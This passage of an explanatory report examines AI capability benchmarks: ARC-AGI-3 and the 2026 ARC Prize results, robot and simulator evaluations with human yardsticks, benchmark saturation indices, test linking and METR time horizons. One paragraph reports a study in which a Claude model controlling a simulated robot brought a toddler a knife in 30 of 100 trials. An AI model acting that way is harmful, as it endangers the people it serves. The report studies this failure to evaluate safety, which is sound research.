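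GPT-6 Astra apparently does something similar without being told to. ARC Prize says it turns unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invents its own shorthand to track them. The Foundation had predicted in its paper that the best ideas from harnesses would end up in the models.

GPT-6 Astra's Standard score of 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and it was achieved on harder games than the public ones. ARC Prize also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. This doesn't give the model a specific percentile, because on each of those levels it could have used slightly fewer actions than the median tester or fewer than every tester.

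People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. A tester got through about nine games in a session, so the Foundation paid at most about $21 per game, including the bonus.

### The 2026 competition

The ARC Prize competition has a different purpose from the leaderboard for commercial models. Entrants must publish their code, and their entries run without internet access, which rules out systems that call GPT or Claude. The 2026 contest had one track for ARC-AGI-2 and one for ARC-AGI-3.

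The Foundation announced the results on 4 December. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner, and four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Nobody won that track's $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score doesn't qualify because the model isn't open and can't run offline on the competition's hardware.

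Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a few graphics cards. For the puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, each agent tries short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. These files serve roughly the same purpose as retained reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

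In about a year, ARC-AGI-2 went from a test that nearly every system failed to one that a compressed open model can mostly solve in twelve hours on four modest graphics cards. The Foundation had already decided that 2026 would be the test's last year in the competition.

### Is a high score evidence of general reasoning?

The main argument in favour is that the games are new to the system and require very little knowledge. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, got no instructions and played private games that differ from the public ones, yet it played most levels more efficiently than the median tester. Most of us would call this quick learning in a person, and it's not obvious why we should use a different word for a machine.

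The series has also been a fairly good signal of advances in AI. Language models without a separate reasoning stage stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-1 while they improved at almost everything else. Scores jumped with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the same kind of reasoning later made coding agents useful. Faisal reports that the Foundation now attributes Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, to the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. Training on coloured grids can't explain that result, so it is some evidence that the improvement in these abilities is real, although the proof came from a different company's model.

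The main argument against treating high scores as evidence of general ability is that systems without it can also do well. ARC Prize describes one 2025 prize-winner, a network with about 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a program that contains no neural network and needs 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

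This means that readers need to know how GPT-6 Astra achieved its score as well as the score itself. The score could still be meaningful, because people built those systems for the puzzles, whereas OpenAI built its model for many kinds of task. A high score would be impressive evidence of general reasoning if the model had never been trained on anything like the games, but much weaker evidence if it had been trained on a million synthetic ones.

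The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months could come from a much better model or from a somewhat better model with a lot of practice, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The public games came out in March, and by September any developer could have generated large numbers of games with the same grid and keys. The private games work differently, which should limit the benefit of practising on these, but a model could still learn useful habits, such as trying every key once before doing anything else.

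It is also not entirely clear which ability the games measure. People see a picture, while the models in these tests read the grid as text, and a player who can't tell that a cluster of numbers is a wall will play badly however well it plans. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on perception, not planning. The Foundation disagrees, and points out that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the existing text format once it had the right harness. But this doesn't settle the question, because the Duke harness let the model run code on its past observations, which may have helped it perceive as well as plan. If perception was the main obstacle, the near-zero scores of March understated how well models could reason, and part of the later rise came from better perception.

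The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but the semi-private set contains only 55 short games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the model "proto-AGI", arguing that nothing yet shows robust human-level intelligence across all of real life, or open-ended invention. That seems about right as a reading of the scores. They are strong evidence that a model can quickly learn the rules of a small, well-defined environment, but weaker evidence about settings where the rules are vague, feedback takes months and other people are involved.

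The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to address invention. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted in July that the Foundation was already working on it, and Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch the test in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The human comparison will probably be harder to arrange. Ten members of the public can establish that a game is solvable in 20 minutes, but most people don't invent anything in that time, and somebody would have to judge whether what they produced was an invention.

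## Tests of physical ability in simulators and on robots

Every ARC-AGI-3 player gets the same grid and the same keys, but robots differ in their arms, grippers and cameras. A physical test therefore measures a robot's body together with its *policy*, the program that controls it. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The human comparison is also more complicated than for puzzles, because a person can do the task by hand or by steering the robot. A policy that does far worse than a person working by hand may still do fairly well compared with a person steering the robot.

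### What a physical sub-test has to fix

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a card for each of 20 tasks, such as closing a laptop or folding a towel. Each card gives the instruction, objects, starting arrangement, site, time limit, conditions for success and steps that earn partial credit.

Setting up objects' starting positions takes a lot of work. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had evaluators lay a transparent picture of the planned layout over the live camera image and move the objects until the two matched. Scores can also depend heavily on the scene. In the simulated half of the study, the policy that did best in standard scenes scored 22.0 out of 100 in them, but only 1.6 when the background, lighting, clutter and objects changed.

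Nguyen and colleagues give partial credit with a simple formula:

progress score = average over trials of (criteria met / criteria listed)

Two policies, MolmoAct2 and G0.5, each tried 25 times to close the laptop. MolmoAct2 succeeded in 28% of its trials and G0.5 in none. Their progress scores were 80% and 26%. MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly closed in 24 trials, while G0.5 touched it and started to lower it every time but got it halfway only once. Progress scores are useful to an engineer, but they depend on how the designer divides the task. If the card had listed "approach the lid" as a fifth step, G0.5's score would have risen to about 41% for the same movements.

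A fair test also fixes how much practice a policy gets. For the 20 tasks, every policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model practises a task five times by controlling a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes.

### The same policy in different bodies

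Nguyen and colleagues trained five policies for four robots, with five tasks for each robot. The success rates were:

| Policy | SO-101 (cheap single arm) | Franka (research-grade arm) | Bimanual-YAM (two arms) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

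GR00T is the best policy on the cheap SO-101 arm but the worst on the two-armed robot, partly because the evaluators stopped its microwave trials there for safety after nine attempts and counted the rest as failures. Each robot has its cameras in different places and needs different commands, from 6 numbers per step for the SO-101 to 14 for the two-armed robot.

The tasks also differ between the robots, so the table can't show how much of each change comes from the body. A cleaner experiment would have all four robots open the same drawer. Even so, an 82% success rate for GR00T means little unless the reader knows which robot GR00T was controlling.

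### Animal-AI

Simulators avoid some of these problems, since every policy can have an identical body and nothing breaks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a small virtual arena with seven classes of object, for tests based on research into animal cognition. A hypothetical test might roll food behind one of two walls and check whether the agent goes to the correct wall. The designers were responding to AI systems that became superhuman at one game but couldn't adapt to another. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a set of 900 test tasks.

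*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents. Children of every age did significantly better than the agents on most of the tests. The comparison is unusually fair in one respect, because children and agents controlled the same simulated body. But the journal received the paper in May 2021, so the agents are more than five years old. The arena also tests whether an agent understands where objects are and how to reach them, but not whether it can handle a slippery object such as a wet plate.

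### BEHAVIOR-1K and its contests

The BEHAVIOR project used surveys to choose household tasks that people would want a robot to do. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) drew 100 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which records how people in the US spend their days. Time spent is an imperfect guide to what people want a robot to do, since many would rather hand over scrubbing than playing with their children. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) therefore surveyed 1,461 people about which of 2,090 activities they wanted a robot to do. Its simulator covers 1,000 activities, with 50 scenes and more than 9,000 object models.

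The designers write each goal as a list of logical conditions, such as "every plate is in the cupboard" and "the cupboard is closed". A policy's Q-score is the fraction of conditions that hold at the end. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, if a goal can be met in several ways, the score uses the best-matched one. The organisers average Q over repeated runs of each task and then over tasks, and rank teams by Q rather than by the share of tasks fully completed.

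A system's Q-score and its completion rate can differ a lot. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one system got a Q-score of 0.70 both for cooking a frozen pie and for tidying a bathroom. It finished the pie in seven runs out of ten but the bathroom in only two, so a user would usually have to finish tidying the bathroom themselves.

The contest has run twice:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
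|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| House-scale scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Hidden test runs per task | 10 | 20 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of the average human time | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Results | First place: Q of 0.260; second place: 0.251 | Second place: Q of 0.615, with 41.2% of runs fully successful |

These figures come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) by He, Ye and colleagues, who took second place that year with a model that predicts upcoming video as well as movements. The rise from 0.26 to 0.62 could overstate or understate progress, because half of the tasks were new and the time limit was tighter. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), by Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, provides a better comparison. On the 50 tasks common to both years, their learned policy improved from 0.260 to 0.371. They won in 2025 but came ninth in 2026, so the field as a whole evidently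 improved faster than they did.

Some of the newest systems have no special robot training. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot through observation and motion tools on 14 tasks, and it averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. They had chosen those 14 because the model did better on them in trials, so the result doesn't show that it would outperform the policy on all 100. They also cite another team whose GPT-6 Astra system fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks in that team's own test, with one attempt at each. That system took over 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation, while the human demonstrations averaged about six minutes.

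A simulator can pause while a model computes its next action, but a real task such as frying food continues during the delay. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules announced a timer for each action, and He and colleagues had to keep their system above one response per second.

The time limits are based on data from people operating the simulated robot remotely, not doing the chores by hand. The 20,000 demonstrations also don't give a human success rate, because they were recorded for training and are not a sample of everything the operators attempted. A Q-score of 0.615 is therefore a criterion-referenced result that doesn't show how the system compares with humans.

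### Trials on real robots

Physical trials are slow. Chen and colleagues needed 3.4 hours for 180 of them, including the time to reset the objects. Larchenko (2026) reports in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* that the top three entries in the RoboEval contest, which ran in simulation, were too close to separate after 50 runs per task, so the organisers ran another 1,000 per task. At the pace of Chen and colleagues, 1,000 physical runs on each of their 18 tasks would take about two weeks without a break.

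Several groups now share the work. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, opened a service that tests other researchers' policies on real robots. *RoboArena* (2025) spread the testing over a network of evaluators who compared policies in pairs. The two main evaluations of 2026 are larger:

| Evaluation | Date | Systems | Tasks and trials | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
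| *RoboArena* | June 2025 | 7 | More than 600 paired trials | Ranking only |
| Chen and colleagues | July 2026 | 10 | 18 tasks, 10 trials each | 12.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, fixed tasks | September–October 2026 | 5 | 20 tasks, 25 trials each | 94% on the two-armed robot, 0% on the humanoid |
| Nguyen and colleagues, open tasks | September–October 2026 | 8 | 5,699 paired trials at 124 sites | 13% in any category of task |

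The last two rows describe the same project and partly the same policies. For the fixed tasks, each policy had trained on demonstrations from the same robot in the same place. For the open tasks, an evaluator in an office, home or factory made up a task using nearby objects, and the policies had no training for it. Across all systems, success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest (1 to 4 out of 10) to 0.4% on the hardest (9 or 10). The fixed-task results are more relevant to a buyer who can collect 100 demonstrations for one job, and the open-task results to anyone hoping for a general household helper.

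General-purpose models also did well in open trials against specialised policies. In 901 trials that paired one of each, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12 points more progress on average than its opponents and GPT-6 Astra made 11 points more, but Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

Humanoid contests produce much higher scores. At the 2026 ICRA robotics conference, 48 teams entered a challenge whose final had three industrial jobs: adjusting the position of metal parts, handling bottles of toiletries, and scanning and sorting parcels. One team got full marks for loading parts with a humanoid, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026). In August, Galbot won an event at the World Humanoid Robot Games with a score of 100% and no remote operation, according to Leiphone's *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*.

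The contest results are consistent with the humanoid's row of zeros in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The contest results are for the best of many teams, each of which could prepare its whole system for a few known jobs. The zeros, on tasks such as hanging up keys, are for five general policies that all got the same 100 demonstrations. Both results are compatible with the OECD experts' view that robots cope much better when people arrange the job around them.

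### Four human yardsticks, with a worked case

Suppose the task is to hang six mugs on a rack, and a laboratory runs 100 trials with each of the following (all of the numbers are invented):

| Who does it | Successes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by hand | 100 | 20 seconds |
| An expert, operating the robot remotely | 80 | 100 seconds |
| Policy A, on the same robot | 60 | 80 seconds |
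| Policy B, on the same robot | 95 | 300 seconds |

The ratings depend on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 60% | 95% |
| Success compared with a person by hand | 40 points lower | 5 points lower |
| Success compared with a remote operator | 20 points lower | 15 points higher |
| Time compared with a person by hand | 4 times as long | 15 times as long |
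| Time compared with a remote operator | 0.8 times as long | 3 times as long |

Policy B is better than the human operator by number of successes, and Policy A is better by speed. Neither performs nearly as well as a person working with two hands. A time limit can completely reverse the ranking. If the laboratory allowed 1.5 times the operator's average time, as the BEHAVIOR contest did in 2026, each trial would end after 150 seconds, and Policy B would probably fail nearly all of them.

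The hand comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to buy the robot, but it makes a poor graded scale because almost every adult can hang up mugs. If 99% of adults never drop one, a robot that drops one mug in a thousand still ranks in the bottom 1%. Adults differ more in speed, so speed would give a more informative percentile, provided a slow, careful robot isn't penalised for a delay that nobody minds.

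Remote operation helps to separate the limits of the body from those of the controller. For time, the two parts multiply:

policy / by hand = (remote operator / by hand) × (policy / remote operator)

For Policy B, this gives 15 = 5 × 3. Even an expert takes five times as long with this robot as with bare hands, so much of the slowness comes from its body and controls. The policy accounts for the remaining factor of three. For Policy A, the formula gives 4 = 5 × 0.8. A better policy might make the robot a little faster, but a better gripper would probably help more.

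The first factor includes the operator's equipment as well as the robot. Operators may see the scene only through cameras and feel nothing when the gripper touches a mug, which is how Policy B can succeed more often than the expert with the same arm. A remote operator's score is therefore a lower bound on how often the robot's body can succeed, and a policy may exceed it.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison on real robots. Expert operators succeeded in every trial on all 18 tasks, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. The arms were clearly good enough, so nearly all of the shortfall must come from the policy. The experts set a much higher standard than first-time operators would have, because each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the demonstrations that the policies learned from.

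In the simulator, three similar experts succeeded only 76% of the time overall and 64% of the time on tasks that need precision. A policy could therefore reach "human level" on simulated precision tasks while failing 36% of the time. This wasn't yet a practical problem, because the best policy in the simulator averaged 8.8% over all tasks.

The humanoid robot's scores of zero can be read the same way. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a human success rate for that robot, but people steered it through each of the five tasks to record the 100 demonstrations. Its body can evidently do the tasks, at least when a person controls it and perhaps after some failed attempts.

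### Do simulator scores predict results on real robots?

Chen and colleagues tested ten policies both ways, which makes theirs the most useful study on this question. The table gives partial-credit scores out of 100:

| Policy | Simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 | 9.0 |
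| π0 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| DM0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of the agreement comes from the two policies at the bottom, which failed at nearly everything in both settings. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.19. InternVLA-A1 came eighth of ten in the simulator and second on the robots. The simulator scores were enough to identify the best policy and the two worst, but were not much use for ordering those in between.

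The simulator used only one of the three robot bodies, but this doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because the correlation is still only about 0.50 when the real results are limited to that body. A more likely explanation is that the simulated and real tasks were different. Chen and colleagues didn't design matched pairs of tasks, so their data can't show how well results on a faithful simulated copy would predict results on the real task. They also point to physical causes such as camera errors, motor delays and unstable contact with objects. DM0's movements were so erratic that people had to watch the robot closely in case they needed to step in, whereas in a simulator jerky movements only lower the score.

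Results from one test on a real robot can also be a poor guide to results from another. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the same five policies on open tasks and again after training on fixed tasks. The rank correlations were −0.20, −0.40 and 0.20 on the three robots that had both kinds of test. Five policies are too few for a precise estimate, and the tasks and training differed, but a correlation of 0.58 looks better next to these. Changing the task seems to be able to change a ranking as much as moving from simulation to reality does.

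Written tests may be a worse guide to physical ability than tests in simulators or on robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. The models often failed to understand their surroundings, a weakness that a written description of the room would hide.

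### Why pairwise rankings have no human level

Pairwise comparison suits real robots because both policies are tested with the same table, lighting and objects, so differences between sites largely cancel out. When Nguyen and colleagues split their sites into two random halves, the rankings from each half matched for about 85% of policy pairs on two of the robots, but only 59% on the SO-101.

Their ratings come from item response theory. The chance of success depends on the policy's ability θ minus the task's difficulty β, through the same formula that Prunty and colleagues use to turn a margin into a probability. The leaderboard shows θ on a scale centred on 1,500, like a chess rating. A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2, but the resulting gap in success rates depends on the task's difficulty. If the lower-rated policy succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the higher-rated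 one should succeed about 14% of the time. On an easier task where the lower-rated policy succeeds 90% of the time, the higher-rated one should succeed about 97% of the time.

A policy can outperform others and still fail most tasks. MolmoAct2 was the strongest of the five specialised policies in all six categories of open task, with an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average system, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks.

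Like the EQ-Bench ratings, these comparisons include no people. Researchers could add a remote operator as a ninth competitor and a person working by hand as a tenth. But if the person never fails, the formula can't give a finite estimate of her ability, because a success rate of 100% requires θ to be infinitely far above β. The evaluators would have to include tasks that people sometimes fail, such as threading a needle within a time limit. Today's robots would probably score close to zero on those tasks, so the gap between them and the person would again be hard to measure.

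## How sub-tests wear out and are replaced

Today's robots would fail a needle-threading test, but perhaps not for long. AI systems improve so quickly that a sub-test can go from too hard to too easy within two years. It can also stop working for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Designers have three main reasons to replace one:

| Reason | What has gone wrong | Warning sign | Usual remedy |
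|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The leading systems all score near the ceiling | Differences between them are no larger than noise | Harder items |
| Contamination or faulty items | Systems have seen the answers, or the answer key is wrong | Scores drop on freshly written items, or experts dispute the key | New items of the same difficulty, or a corrected key |
| Narrowness | Systems pass without the wider ability | High scores here, low scores on other tests of the same ability | A different kind of task |

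EQ-Bench moved from rating emotions to role-play because the rating task was too narrow. Harder rating questions would have made high scores more difficult to reach, but they might still have measured general reasoning.

One test can have several of these problems at once. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs and checks the fixes with automated tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing had automated tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the benchmark's code. So when scores level off below 100%, the remaining items may be faulty rather than hard.

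### GLUE, MMLU and their successors

The best-known replacements are in tests of language and knowledge:

| Test | Released | Best system at launch | Human baseline | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | About 70 | 87.1 | 88.4 by July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 in January 2021, 91.3 by late 2022 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 34.5% for online workers; about 89.8% estimated for experts | About 90% by late 2024 |
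| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | None | About 90% by the end of 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | None | 37.5% by November 2025 |

GLUE is a set of nine English language tasks, and systems took about 15 months to pass its human baseline. That baseline came from majority votes among five briefly trained crowdworkers, so a typical worker presumably scored lower. SuperGLUE kept the format but used harder tasks, and systems took about 20 months to pass its human baseline.

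GLUE was also too narrow. Several of its tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another. Akhtar and colleagues cite research that found models often relied on superficial cues such as shared words. A model that does this will classify "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer".

MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. When the test came out, GPT-3 already beat the online workers who had taken it, but models took about four more years to reach the estimated expert score of 89.8%. The designers based that estimate on the results of strong candidates in real exams, and made educated guesses where they had no results.

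By late 2024, as Romero and colleagues note, leading models scored around 90% on MMLU. A re-check called MMLU-Redux estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors. Even a system that knew every answer would lose marks where the answer key was wrong, so the real ceiling was below 100% and models had less room to improve than their scores suggested.

MMLU-Pro has harder questions than MMLU and up to ten options each, which makes guessing less useful. A system that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. The best models still reached about 90% within a year and a half.

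Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Its designers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. Gemini 3 Pro scored the 37.5% shown in the table, and the best score is presumably well above that after another year of progress. Difficult questions are also hard to check. In July 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

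Human baselines got worse as tests were replaced. GLUE had a measured baseline, MMLU had a partly estimated one, and MMLU's successors had none. This matters little for ranking AI systems, but a graded battery needs a human reference group to give a human percentile. Harder tests can still include such a group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report an average of about 70% for experts in the relevant fields and 85% to 88% for leading models.

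### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' reports on their own models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. The definition doesn't require systems to reach human level, because a test can still separate systems that all outperform people.

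They turn this into an index from the scores of the first-placed and fifth-placed systems, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Here m would normally be the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise show almost no noise. S is close to 1 when the top five are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart.

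Suppose the leading system scores 0.90 on a 400-item test and the fifth scores 0.88:

| Items counted (m) | SE | R | S | Study's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the square root of 400 | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.96 | Very high saturation |
| 400 | 0.022 | 0.90 | 0.44 | Moderate saturation |

The same scores produce two different labels, so S, unlike the number of items, isn't a fixed property of a test. In the study's own sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label when the researchers switched from the square root to the full count, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether either needs replacing.

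The index also measures saturation against the best score so far, not the maximum possible score. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, got an S of 0.99 even though its leading systems scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it may end when a better kind of model arrives. MATH-500 has the opposite problem. Its top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an S of 0.92. With all 500 items counted, S would be about 0.14, or "low saturation", even though the leader could gain less than one point.

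A designer with access to the individual answers can improve on either version. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both systems answered the same items. In the 400-item example, the leader got 360 right and the fifth system got 352. If the leader solved 12 items that the fifth system missed, and the fifth system solved 4 that the leader missed, the standard error of the difference is about 0.01. R is 2.0, just enough for the difference to count as real by the usual standard. If they disagreed on many more items, the same gap of 8 would be weaker evidence of a real difference.

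#### What predicts saturation

With the square-root rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an S of at least 0.7). Counting every item would lower S for all of them, so fewer would reach 0.7.

In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. The effect of age was modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Size matters partly because the formula for S includes the number of items. With scores of 0.90 and 0.88, a 100-item test gets an S of 0.98 and a 10,000-item test gets 0.82. Writing more items is still good advice, since larger tests separate systems better.

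Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and they warn designers against relying on secrecy. But only four of the 60 tests were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private tests in general would run from about 7% to 93%, which is too wide to show whether keeping items private is worthwhile. Secrecy might also protect against contamination without preventing saturation, because systems can master a private test without having seen its items.

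According to the study's abstract, benchmarks written by experts hold up better than crowdsourced ones. This may be right, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the effect of who wrote them is hard to separate from the effect of age. Leading systems have also now largely solved the static puzzles in ARC-AGI, one of the study's examples of a durable expert-written benchmark.

### Linking a new sub-test to an old one

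When a harder sub-test replaces an easier one, scores fall even though no system has got worse. Romero and colleagues point out that a human baseline also loses most of its use when a benchmark changes. Their solution is to label items by demand and tie the labels to the world population. The more common solution, which publishers of human tests have used for decades, is to *link* the two tests by measuring how much harder the new one is.

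To link a new test to the one it replaces, designers need the two to share either questions or test takers. Sharing questions takes little work, because designers only have to put some old questions in the new test. But if those questions have leaked, recent systems will do unusually well on them. The unseen questions will then look harder than they are, and the link will overstate the systems' ability. With shared test takers, the same systems take both tests in full. This takes more work but doesn't depend on a few old questions staying secret.

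Item response theory, the method behind the robot ratings of Nguyen and colleagues, can put the shared results on a common scale. The formula is the same, with θ for the test taker's ability and β for the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher. Fuller versions of the model add a term for how sharply an item separates strong from weak test takers, and often another for lucky guesses.

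In an invented example, all items on the old test have a difficulty of 0. Systems A, B and C take both tests. A newer system, D, takes only the new one, and a sample of adults took only the old one. The figures in brackets are predictions:

| Test taker | Ability θ | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| System B | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| System C | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| System D | 5 | (99%) | 88% |
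| Average adult | 0.5 | 62% | (8%) |

The old scores give the abilities of A, B and C. C gets half of the new items right, so their difficulty equals C's ability, which is 3. The results of A and B agree with this. D gets 88% right, which puts its ability two units above that difficulty, at 5. C and D are 38 percentage points apart on the new test, but would have been only about four points apart on the old one, where both scores would have been close to the ceiling.

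The prediction for people is much less certain because it assumes that the new items are harder for people by the same amount as for machines. Suppose the new test was built from questions that AI systems got wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam was, and adults score 50% on it. D is then two units above the average adult on these items, rather than the 4.5 units the link implied. Linking through AI systems keeps their ratings comparable with one another, but only new human data can show whether the comparison with people still holds.

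If the old test has 100 items, the standard error of C's estimated ability is about 0.46 units, twice B's, because near the ceiling a few lucky answers change the estimate a lot. A, which scores 5% on the new test, has the same problem there. The best systems for linking the tests score near the middle on both, and there may be none left if the designers wait until the old test has worn out.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

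The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same idea on a larger scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in October 2025, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from overall benchmark scores, without needing each model's answers to individual questions.

Two models that never took the same test can be compared using other models that took both tests. If model X took only MMLU and model Z took only Humanity's Last Exam, the scores of several models that took both can be used to place X and Z on one scale. The index can therefore continue as new benchmarks replace saturated ones. Long chains of indirect comparisons are less reliable than direct comparisons because each link adds some error.

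The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, and neither number represents the level of an average person. The index also gives each model a single number, which would hide the unevenness across domains that a graded battery is meant to show. A battery could apply the same method to each domain separately, if enough systems took enough tests in each.

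### A scale measured in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a scale that doesn't depend so heavily on keeping the same tests. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The underlying curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the system should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour ones. This is the item response formula again, but with difficulty measured by timing people instead of estimated from the systems' results. METR can therefore retire a task and add another without changing the unit.

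METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so three people who need one, two and four hours give a figure of two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the AI system itself works, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

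An average success rate of 50% can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

#### From old tasks to new ones

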